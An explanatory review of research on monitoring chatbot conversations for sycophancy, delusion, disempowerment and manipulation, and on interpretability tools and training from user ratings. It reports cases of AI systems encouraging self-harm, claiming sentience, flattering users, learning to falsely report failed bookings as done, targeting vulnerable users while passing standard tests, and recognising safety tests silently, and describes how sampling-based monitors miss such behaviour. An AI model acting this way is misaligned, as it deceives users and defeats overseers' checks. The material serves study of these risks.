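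A chatbot can make a user more confident in a wrong guess even when every reply is accurate. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines a chatbot that offers examples chosen to fit what the user already thinks, and adapts a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. People learn that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule and try to work out the rule. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" might ask a chatbot for more examples and get 8-10-12 and 20-22-24. Both fit the guess, but they also fit Wason's actual rule, any three rising numbers. The user can't tell from these examples which rule is right, but a user who treats them as fresh evidence becomes more confident in the guess.

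The models show that even a user who reasons perfectly can develop distorted beliefs this way. Finding out how often this happens requires studying real conversations.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation might disempower someone:

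- Reality distortion: the AI confirms or fails to challenge beliefs that are false or have no basis.
- Value judgement distortion: the user leaves moral judgements to the AI, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion: the user leaves it to the AI to make personal decisions or carry them out, for example by writing a break-up message.

The researchers rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did next. They also rated four conditions that might make it more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability.

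A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine programming. A larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since rating a severe case as moderate would count as agreement.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
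| Severe potential for value judgement or action distortion | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe vulnerability | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The figure was about 5% for health, about 5% for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of use. An overall average would therefore obscure the higher rates outside software.

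In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were lower where the transcript showed that someone had acted against their values, often because the person expressed regret, such as by saying "it wasn't me" about a message the AI had drafted. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

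The severity scales suggest that both views of harm are partly right. A single reply, such as one confirming a government plot against the user, can make a conversation count as severe for reality distortion. A conversation counts as severe for action distortion only if the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life, which no single turn could show. The potential for reality distortion usually grew during a conversation. The potential for the other two kinds of distortion mostly stayed level, with the user repeatedly returning for the same kind of help, so a monitor that looked only for escalation would miss it.

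### Logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled each message using a list of 28 codes, reading only that message and the three before it.

The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. After a message from either side expressing romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Moore and colleagues point out that such messages could cause long conversations or result from them. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show which codes distinguish a harmful conversation from a merely intense one.

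Some replies in the same logs were dangerous on their own. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. A reply that encourages self-harm should never reach the user, even if it isn't part of a pattern.

### When problems first appear

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 for 14 human-like behaviours, such as claims to have feelings or a body. Each model took part in 960 simulated conversations of five turns. For nine of the behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the first turn, so a test that examined only first replies would have missed many of them.

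This doesn't show that the behaviours build up, though. If a rare behaviour were equally likely in each of the five turns, about 80% of its first appearances would still come after the first turn. Ibrahim and colleagues do have better evidence of build-up. After a turn with one of these behaviours, the next was more likely to contain one too, especially for the rarer kinds.

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow rules against encouraging intimacy, dependence and needlessly long conversations. Most of their tests use only an opening message. They also collected 229 real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply kept the rules but a later one broke them, and had 16 models reply at each turn. Grok-4.7, the model with the fewest violations, broke at least one rule in 39% of these conversations, compared with 32% of the opening-message tests. Part of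 the increase comes from having more replies in which to break a rule.

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked sixth on opening messages but 14th on the longer conversations, so anyone choosing a model by its first replies would have misjudged it. It fell mainly because it flattered users and imitated casual human speech much more often in the longer conversations.

In a further test, a language model played the user for three more exchanges. Models broke a particular rule within those three replies in 82.4% of cases where their first reply had broken it, and in 45.9% of cases where their first reply had kept it. These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose opening messages that tend to provoke violations and used older models.

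*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) directly compares detecting risk by turn with detecting it by conversation. The study tested a system from Sword Health that checks each user message, together with the earlier turns, for a risk of self-harm or violence. If the system finds one, it gives the chatbot instructions for its reply. Psychologists labelled simulated conversations to provide the correct answers for the test.

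| Measure | By turn | By conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Risky cases detected (sensitivity) | 57% | 92% |
| Safe cases left unflagged (specificity) | 96% | 85% |

Over a whole conversation, the system has several chances to notice a real risk or raise a false alarm. Sensitivity by turn is low partly because psychologists disagree about where the risk starts. When more than one psychologist found risk in a conversation, they chose the same starting turn only 61% of the time. In a quarter of these conversations, their choices were more than one turn apart.

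It seems easier to agree that a conversation is dangerous than to agree on when it became dangerous. But a chatbot has to reply before the conversation ends, and the system improved its replies. With the system on, the estimated chance that GPT-5-chat responded properly to a user at risk rose from 62.9% to 88.5%. The system looks for danger in what users write. It would probably be harder to tell when the AI influenced a user, because people seldom say when they were influenced.

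### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether small amounts of influence add up. They gave 3,160 people a custom chatbot and four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that covertly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

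Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer three-question scale, the covert effect was just detectable and about a tenth the size of the open one.

Much of the gap arose because people received so little persuasion. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. When it did come up, the sentences about it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

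However, more exposure didn't produce more change in opinion. The third of people whose earlier chats suggested the most openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions didn't change more. Weekly surveys also showed no clear growth in the effect. The effect was larger among people who had an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, which suggests the effect may fade, although these people were not a random group.

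The experiment is good evidence that occasional asides on a political subject don't add up to a large change of opinion. It is much weaker evidence about dependence or delusion, because the people in the study typically heard a few brief arguments against their own view, while the users in Moore and colleagues' logs kept returning to chatbots that agreed with them and built on what they had said before. The result also doesn't favour the single turn as a unit, since the most effective influence was a sustained conversation on one subject, which is longer than a turn and much shorter than eight weeks.

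### Rules for combining turns

An overseer who scores turns but cares about whole conversations needs a rule for combining the scores. The simplest is to flag a conversation if the detector flags any turn in it. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless turns and its errors are independent. The chance that a harmless conversation of 20 turns gets no flags is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the rule wrongly flags about 64% of such conversations.

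The overseer could require three flags instead. The chance of exactly k false flags in 20 turns is

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k turns out of 20. This gives 0.358 for no flags, 0.377 for one and 0.189 for two, which add up to about 0.925. The three-flag rule therefore flags only about 7.5% of harmless conversations.

The three-flag rule works less well, however, when the harm lies in one turn. Suppose a 20-turn conversation contains a single false deadline, and the detector catches 76% of such lies. The rule is usually triggered only if there are also two false alarms in other turns, so it flags only about 20% of these conversations. A sensible overseer would act on a single flag for the most serious behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm, and count flags for behaviour that matters only when repeated.

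The threshold also has to suit the length of the conversation. In a harmless conversation of 100 turns, the same detector would produce three or more false flags 88% of the time. Counting only the flags in the latest 20 turns would prevent old errors from accumulating, but would miss slower patterns.

All these figures assume independent errors, and in practice errors are likely to cluster. Suppose 90% of harmless conversations are ordinary and have a false flag rate of 1% per turn. The other 10% contain role-play that confuses the detector, and their rate is 41%. The average is still 5%, but the rules now behave differently:

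| Rule | Harmless conversations flagged, independent errors | Harmless conversations flagged, clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 64% | 26% |
| Three flags | 7.5% | 10% |

Nearly all the false alarms under the three-flag rule now come from role-play. Three flags in a role-play can repeat a single misunderstanding, so they are much weaker evidence than three independent flags. Akpinar and colleagues report a possible example. In conversations with the companion app Replika, a language model used as the only judge flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming to have a body, perhaps because it took stage directions in role-play literally.

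Real violations also cluster within conversations. In Huang and colleagues' test with a simulated user, models whose first reply had kept a rule broke it in 25.6% of second replies, rising to 31.5% of fourth replies. If the replies were independent, even a constant rate of 25.6% would mean that about 59% of cases (1 − 0.744³) had a violation in at least one of these three replies. The actual figure was 45.9%, because some conversations had several violations.

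An overseer should test a rule for combining results from single turns on whole conversations that people have judged harmless, and count how often it raises an alarm. Multiplying the error rates for single turns can overestimate or underestimate that rate.

### Privacy and separate sessions

A monitor can read more than the single turn it labels, and the studies differ in how much the labeller can read.

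| Study | What gets a label | What the labeller reads |
|---|---|---|
| Akpinar and colleagues | One AI reply | Mainly that reply |
| Moore and colleagues | One message | That message and the three before it |
| Huang and colleagues | One AI reply | The conversation up to that point |
| Areias and colleagues | One user message | That message and all earlier turns |
| Sharma and colleagues | One conversation | The whole conversation |

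None of these labellers reads the user's earlier conversations. The 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study had 4,761 conversations, about 250 each, and half of the conversations were no longer than 14 messages. One user saved a message that restored the chatbot's personality and pasted it into several new conversations. If each of those conversations had only one or two flags, an alarm that required three flags in one conversation would never go off.

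A company has to keep a record of a person to follow them across sessions. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to analysing single transcripts, so they usually couldn't tell whether someone had acted on the AI's advice. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had to use conversations that users had rated to study trends over a year. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

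Akpinar and colleagues recommend scoring only the AI's replies, avoiding routine human review of real conversations, and keeping encrypted results no longer than the monitoring requires. The last recommendation is hard to apply to harm that builds up slowly, because nobody knows in advance whether a pattern will take a week or a year to appear.

A company could store a weekly count of flags for each user and delete the text. This would reveal less than a transcript, but a record that a chatbot had professed love to a named customer forty times would still be very personal. The company also couldn't correct old counts if it later found that the detector had misclassified role-play. Akpinar and colleagues warn against using the flags to judge individual users at all, which leaves open what a company should do when one person's count keeps rising.

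Auditors can detect some slow influence without any user data. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could check whether chatbots begin to give more political answers to the same prompts. This could expose a hidden instruction like the one in their experiment, because the instruction affects every user's conversations. It would be much less useful for detecting dependence, which develops over one person's history with the chatbot.

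## Can people read what a learned unit means?

The detectors in those studies look for behaviour that somebody described beforehand, such as claiming emotions or encouraging self-harm. A unit learned from data might capture influence that nobody has described, but an overseer would have to work out what the unit means before judging whether it is harmful.

Correlation alone doesn't show what a learned unit means, because a unit that often precedes transfers may mark a sales tactic or only a topic. A unit that predicts harm can still help choose which conversations a person should read, even if its meaning is unknown. Prediction alone is a weaker reason to block replies, because an overseer who doesn't know why a unit predicts harm can't tell when it will stop doing so, or explain to a customer what the assistant did wrong.

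People often use "learned unit" to mean either a code in a latent-action system or a direction in a chatbot's internal activity. The code certainly helped to produce the reply, but nobody knows in advance what it means. An ordinary chatbot has no such codes, so researchers search for a direction, which is a pattern of activity that gets stronger when, for example, the chatbot flatters someone. They usually know what they were looking for, but they have to show that the pattern helps to produce the flattery.

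### Naming the codes

*Unsupervised Discrete Sentence Representation Learning for Interpretable Neural Dialog Generation* (Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi, 2018), an early test, set two conditions for a readable code. It should capture something important about a whole sentence, and it should mean the same thing in every conversation. The encoder therefore took only the sentence as input, without the conversation before it.

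They also identified a reason why codes can end up meaning nothing. The usual KL penalty, which keeps an encoder close to an even spread over the codes, has two parts when averaged over all sentences x:

average of KL[q(z | x) ‖ p(z)] = I(z, x) + KL[q(z) ‖ p(z)]

I(z, x) is the mutual information, which measures how much the code z reveals about the sentence. The last term measures how unevenly the system uses its codes overall. Training to reduce the whole penalty therefore also pushes the mutual information down. Zhao and colleagues kept only the last term, which roughly quadrupled the information in the codes on one collection of text.

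They built two versions. One learned its codes by rebuilding each sentence, and the other by predicting the sentences before and after it. To see whether the codes matched human dialogue acts, the researchers applied up to 125 codes to the Switchboard phone calls and measured homogeneity:

homogeneity = 1 − H(act | code) / H(act)

H(act) is the uncertainty about an utterance's dialogue act, and H(act | code) is what remains once the code is known. A score of 1 means that each code contains only one kind of act. The rebuilding version scored 0.48 and the neighbour-predicting version 0.33, so knowing the code removed about half the uncertainty at best. Both scored much lower for the topic of the call, at 0.08 and 0.13, which suggests that the codes didn't just reflect what people talked about.

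An overseer might want codes that match human labels poorly, because such codes group utterances differently from the existing list. So the researchers also tested whether people could name the codes. Two experts saw five utterances from each code, taken from conversations with an assistant for navigation, weather and scheduling, and gave the code a name such as "requests". Five crowd workers then saw the name with five other utterances from the same code and picked the ones that fitted.

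| Measure | Codes learned by rebuilding the sentence | Codes learned by predicting its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between experts | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| Agreement between workers (kappa) | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Utterances that fitted the name | 71.3% | 74.9% |

People could name these codes, but more than a quarter of the utterances didn't fit their code's name. The conversations were also about simple tasks, and a request for the weather is much easier to recognise than a subtle appeal to someone's pride.

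An overseer who logs a system's choices also needs to know whether each reply carries the code the system chose for it. Zhao and colleagues checked this by running finished replies back through the encoder. With additional training to make replies match their codes, about 94% matched for both versions on the simple tasks. On Switchboard, 95% matched for the rebuilding version but only 61% for the other, so a log of the second version's choices would have been wrong about nearly four replies in ten.

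These results apply to codes that cover a whole sentence. They give little reason to think people can read the codes in systems that pick one for every token, such as the 2026 system with 128 codes, whose designers say they don't know what the codes capture.

### Finding a direction

As an ordinary language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a way to find personality traits in them. The method comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic. It starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. The model writes some replies that show the trait and others that don't, and the researchers subtract one average from the other:

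v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Suppose each reply were represented by only two numbers, with flattering replies averaging (3, 1) and plain ones (1, 1). The difference between the averages is (2, 0), so the direction depends only on the first number. A new reply at (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 along this direction, closer to the flattering average of 3 than to the plain average of 1. The second number, 4, doesn't affect the score, whatever it represents.

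A monitor can use such scores to watch for a trait while the model writes. A developer can also shift the reply by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations h:

h ← h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it, without retraining. If the model flatters people less when α is negative, that is evidence that the direction affects flattery and isn't just correlated with it.

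The name can still be wrong. If all the flattering examples were also longer than the plain ones, the direction would partly measure length. A method that starts from a description also has the main weakness of a fixed list, which is that someone has to think of the trait first.

### The assistant axis

Researchers can also look for directions without deciding beforehand what they should mean. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 characters, such as a reviewer or a ghost, and averaged the activations for each character. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most.

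The main direction was easy to name, with consultants and reviewers at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. The characters fell in almost the same positions along it in all three models. Other directions were harder to name. The third direction in Llama 3.3 had an idealist, a survivor and an evangelist at one end, and a robot, a mathematician, a virus and "void" at the other. The researchers labelled it as running from passionate to robotic, but added a question mark. Gemma 2's third direction was almost unrelated to Llama's.

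For the rest of the study, the researchers used a simpler direction close to the main one, which they call the assistant axis. It is the average activations when the model answers as itself, minus the average across the characters. To check that the name fits, they shifted models' activations along this axis. When they told Qwen 3 to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer. When they shifted it away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

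Lu and colleagues then measured where the three models were on the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns. Other AI models played the users, and a person checked that the transcripts seemed natural. The three models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

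The user's latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had changed since the previous reply. The model may therefore be responding mostly to what the user has just said, although the researchers' name for this movement, "persona drift", suggests a gradual slide. The score may also partly reflect the subject. A user who mentions their trembling hands will get a different kind of reply from one who asks for a checklist, and the difference isn't necessarily a fault.

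Position on the axis did predict harm somewhat. In another test, a model answered a harmless question in character and then got a harmful request. The further its first answer was from the assistant end, the more often it complied, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But a monitor that used only this position would treat a model playing an angel and one playing a demon alike, because the two were about equally far from the assistant end, even though the demon gave harmful answers more often.

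The axis was more useful for intervention. Lu and colleagues set a floor and raised the score to it whenever it fell below:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h · v is the score and τ is the floor. In the two models tested, the method cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that ask for a dangerous character, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

### Building a harmful companion

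Pushing a chatbot along several directions at once can make it behave badly towards distressed people. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) did this in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* to study such behaviour without waiting for it to harm real users. They found directions for up to eight traits, such as minimising distress, reinforcing paranoia and romanticising attachment, in three open models.

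Adding even one direction at high strength could make the models incoherent. The researchers therefore recorded activations on 500 varied prompts, found the main directions of variation, and kept only the part of each trait's direction that lay along them. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), and a separate judge rated coherence from 0 to 100. The table shows the settings chosen for the strongest traits.

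| Model | Single message, normal | Single message, steered | 20 turns, normal | 20 turns, steered | Coherence over 20 turns, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.9 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 84 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.5 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 63 |

The Llama result is the most informative because that model's replies still made sense. The other two models' low scores may partly reflect garbled replies.

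Chia and colleagues take the lower scores over 20 turns as a sign that harm accumulates. However, no real or simulated user responded to the chatbot. Each "turn" was one sentence from a prewritten message, so the chatbot's replies had no effect on the next sentence. The experiment shows that steered replies can get worse as a conversation grows, but it doesn't show that a person would have been drawn in.

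The steered models still refused ordinary harmful requests. On a standard set of 520, Llama gave unsafe answers to 5.4% before steering and 0.2% afterwards. A developer who ran only that test would have concluded that steering made the model safer.

The study also shows that the names of directions can be unreliable, since an overseer who knew only the names would have predicted the wrong behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 100, steering raised Llama's score for romanticising attachment from 4 to 64, but its score for inadequate crisis response only from 0 to 7. The traits may have worked against each other, since Chia and colleagues define an inadequate crisis response as repeatedly refusing to help, which an effusive companion doesn't do.

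### Turning activations into text

A newer method describes activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations at a single token and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training rewards the pair for a small error:

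share explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / total variation in the activations)

The finished pairs explained 60% to 80% of the variation. Nobody has to choose traits or questions in advance, so a description can mention something the overseer hadn't thought of. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had classed the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

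In a further test, reported in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage on Korean history, the verbaliser's description included a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more accurate than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An overseer can catch an invented quotation by checking the transcript, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way.

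The computation required is another limit. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each token it examines, so describing every token of a 200-token reply would take about 100,000 tokens. A company can do that for a suspicious conversation, but not for everything its assistant generates.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reported that translating activations into text is proving tractable and that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic already uses. They aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has shifted from trying to fully explain how models work to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

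One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what it does. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### An action, an intention or a state

A description of activations might refer to a state, such as the model having classed the user as a Russian speaker, or to a plan for what comes next, so it isn't a record of an action. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit".

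Timing can help distinguish a plan from a reaction. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

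The same reasoning applies to A3 in the investment conversation. If a description mentioned an invented deadline before the assistant began the sentence, that would be evidence of a plan, but a mention that appeared only after "five" would be weaker evidence. In either case, the assistant acts on the user only when it sends the sentence, so if a monitor blocked A3, there would be a plan but no completed action. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) also find that some concepts a model is ready to express never appear in its output.

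### What would show that a description is faithful

Accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that people can read the descriptions, because the two copies could develop a private code that looks like English but means something else. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

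The verbaliser may also write what a reader would expect. Before the main training, it learned from summaries in which another model guessed what a language model would be "thinking" at a given point in a text. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. A description might therefore sound plausible partly because the verbaliser learned to imitate plausible guesses.

Better evidence comes from changing a description and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and related words, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In another test, the descriptions said that the model would get a reward for even numbers, and the researchers changed the reward to a penalty. The model then gave odd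 numbers more often, although the edit hadn't mentioned odd numbers.

Beliefs are harder to check. The descriptions sometimes indicated that Opus 4.6 had recognised a safety test without saying so. To test this, the researchers compared tests with real use, pushed the activations towards or away from "this is a test", and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. The share of transcripts with such descriptions generally rose and fell as expected. According to Anthropic, it was 26% for a set of coding problems and under 1% for real conversations.

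Those percentages depend heavily on sampling. The researchers examined 50 tokens per transcript. In a blackmail test, they found less awareness than the model's text openly expressed, because the sample often missed the passage that showed it. A monitor that sampled a long sales conversation the same way could miss a one-sentence lie.

An overseer could test a verbaliser on the false deadline. The assistant would write "The offer closes at five today" twice, once with a product record that lists this deadline and once with a record that lists none. A code that depends only on the sentence would be the same both times, but the activations could differ because the model has also read the record. If, over many such pairs, the verbaliser's description mentioned an unsupported deadline only when the record listed none, the overseer could use it to tell a lie from an honest warning in the same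 words.

If the descriptions were the same, the overseer would learn less, because the model might not have registered that the deadline was missing, or the verbaliser might have failed to express it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that some information in activations may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

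## What happens when a unit is used to steer the model

An overseer who has chosen a unit will usually want to use it in a rule, a penalty or a reward, as well as count it. Behaviour may then change in ways that make the unit a less accurate description of it. People argued about this problem long before chatbots, over office software called the Coordinator.

### Labels for office messages

Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores based the Coordinator on the theory of speech acts. Winograd (1987) describes how it worked in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*. To write to a colleague, a worker chose an act such as "Request" or "Offer" from a menu. If the worker chose "Request", the program displayed "What is your request?" and then prompted for dates by which the colleague should reply and finish the work. It never interpreted the text. A worker could write just "Noon?"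 and rely on the colleague to know that it meant lunch.

The colleague could promise, decline, make a counter-offer or report that the work was already done. After promising, they could no longer decline, though they could cancel the promise. Because the messages had labels, the program could show people which promises they still had to keep. A "Free-form" option covered remarks that didn't fit any of the acts.

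Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, argued that building software on speech acts brings with it "an agenda of discipline and control". What people mean depends partly on how others respond, so an utterance often has no single intention to label. The Coordinator still required speakers to choose a label, and it kept a record that others could later use to hold them to account. In an example Suchman took from the sociologist Harvey Sacks, adults classed certain young drivers as "teenagers", but the drivers called themselves "hotrodders" and decided for themselves who counted as one. On this view, people gain some control over others by getting them to accept a set of categories. Suchman also cited reports that workers used some parts of the Coordinator and ignored the rest.

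In *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, Winograd (1994) replied with a story about accounting. His grandfather ran a small business out of his pocket, paying suppliers from it and putting customers' money into it. That worked with one or two employees, but a larger business needed records other people could follow. Winograd argued that 10,000 people spread around the world likewise can't settle every misunderstanding face to face, so they need shared, explicit categories for who has promised what.

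He conceded that explicit categories had worked much better for managing engineering changes at a large manufacturer than for researchers at a telecommunications laboratory. He also agreed that workers must help design any representation of their work, and that it is dangerous to believe a representation captures everything that matters to them.

Suchman (1995), in *Speech Acts and Voices*, answered that the political question is who defines categories and who has to live under them, and that the objection had never been to categories themselves. The Coordinator's categories reflected managers' concerns, and presenting them as universal hid everyone else's concerns.

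Winograd's comparison with accounting is persuasive about cooperation at a distance, but nobody can check a label against an intention the way an accountant can check the books against the cash. His 1987 paper includes a case that is awkward for his position. Nurses on a Norwegian hospital ward kept written records of treatment, and patients could sue them over mistakes. This gave the nurses a reason to leave mistakes out, so using the records to judge people threatened to make the records less accurate.

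### When the labelled party is a model

Office workers chose their own labels from a menu, could ignore parts of it, and could complain about it. A model's labels usually come from a separate classifier, and training uses them to change the model over thousands of examples, whether or not the model understands the category or objects to it. Training strengthens whatever scored well, including replies that fall just outside the label.

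The problem is more direct if the model labels its own turns, because the smallest change that avoids a penalty for "pressure" is to pick another label and keep the same sentence. The Coordinator had the same weakness, since a worker could select "Offer" and write a threat.

Suchman's question about who defines the categories still matters, but mainly for users. A company might decide, without asking customers, that a false deadline counts as pressure but a second push after a customer hesitates does not. Winograd's argument for shared categories also holds, because a regulator can't compare two banks' assistants if each bank uses its own list of categories. His condition that the people concerned help with the design would mean asking customers what they experience as pressure.

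### What each unit lets an overseer change

The four units allow different interventions, which take effect at different times.

| Unit | Intervention | How soon it can act | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech act | A rule, such as "never assert a deadline that the product record doesn't support" | From the next reply, if the rule is in the model's instructions | Questions, presuppositions, one-sided facts |
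| Dialogue act or manipulative cue | A penalty for the label during training | When the company releases the retrained model | Tactics missing from the list, and cases the labeller overlooks |
| Latent action | A different code, chosen before the model writes the words | Before the reply exists | The words that come from the code, and what other codes can express |
| Tool call | A hold until somebody approves | Between the request and its execution | Everything the assistant says to get the approval |

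In the investment conversation, the rule about deadlines would forbid A3 but not the question "Do you really want to miss this?", which presupposes that there is something to miss without asserting anything. Developers' broader honesty rules cover false impressions, but a program can check a deadline against a product record far more easily than it can check an impression.

A training penalty would come too late for this user, but a monitor could use the same label to block A3. Changing the code, or shifting an internal direction in an ordinary chatbot, would intervene earlier. Neither change guarantees that the model's words will be honest, and a model that learns only which codes to choose can still learn to exploit a careless judge or simulated user.

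Holding the transfer for the user's approval protects the money but doesn't protect the user's decision. The user believes the deadline is real, so they would approve the transfer. A compulsory one-day wait would do more, because it would leave time to call the sister whatever the assistant had said.

Quick interventions may also be weak. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that a model's standing instructions are easy to change but affect it less than further training does. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it much more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In August,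 OpenAI released models it had trained specifically to be less sycophantic.

### Training on what users like

The GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Several months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had tested what effects such a reward can have. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Meta's Llama-3-8B on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to the users, the users rated the conversations, and training made well-rated behaviour more likely.

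The model began as an ordinary, safety-trained chatbot and learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When users wanted support for a bad idea, such as taking drugs again, it learned to encourage them. In another task, it had to make a booking, such as a flight, with a tool that returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

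A model can learn such behaviour even when few users reward it. Williams and colleagues repeated the drug-use experiment and others like it with only 2% of users giving good ratings for harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background details and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This makes the behaviour hard to find by sampling. Even if the model misbehaved with all of the 2%, a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no harmful ones.

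Standard tests didn't detect the harmful behaviour either. Training on user ratings often left the model's scores on public sycophancy tests unchanged, and in the 2% experiment the scores matched the original model's. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training material, improved the scores but did little to reduce the behaviour.

The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, and in the booking task it stopped the model from learning to lie. But the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. An overseer could have caught the lie by comparing the reply with the log of the failed booking, but that check would not catch the question because it contains no false claim.

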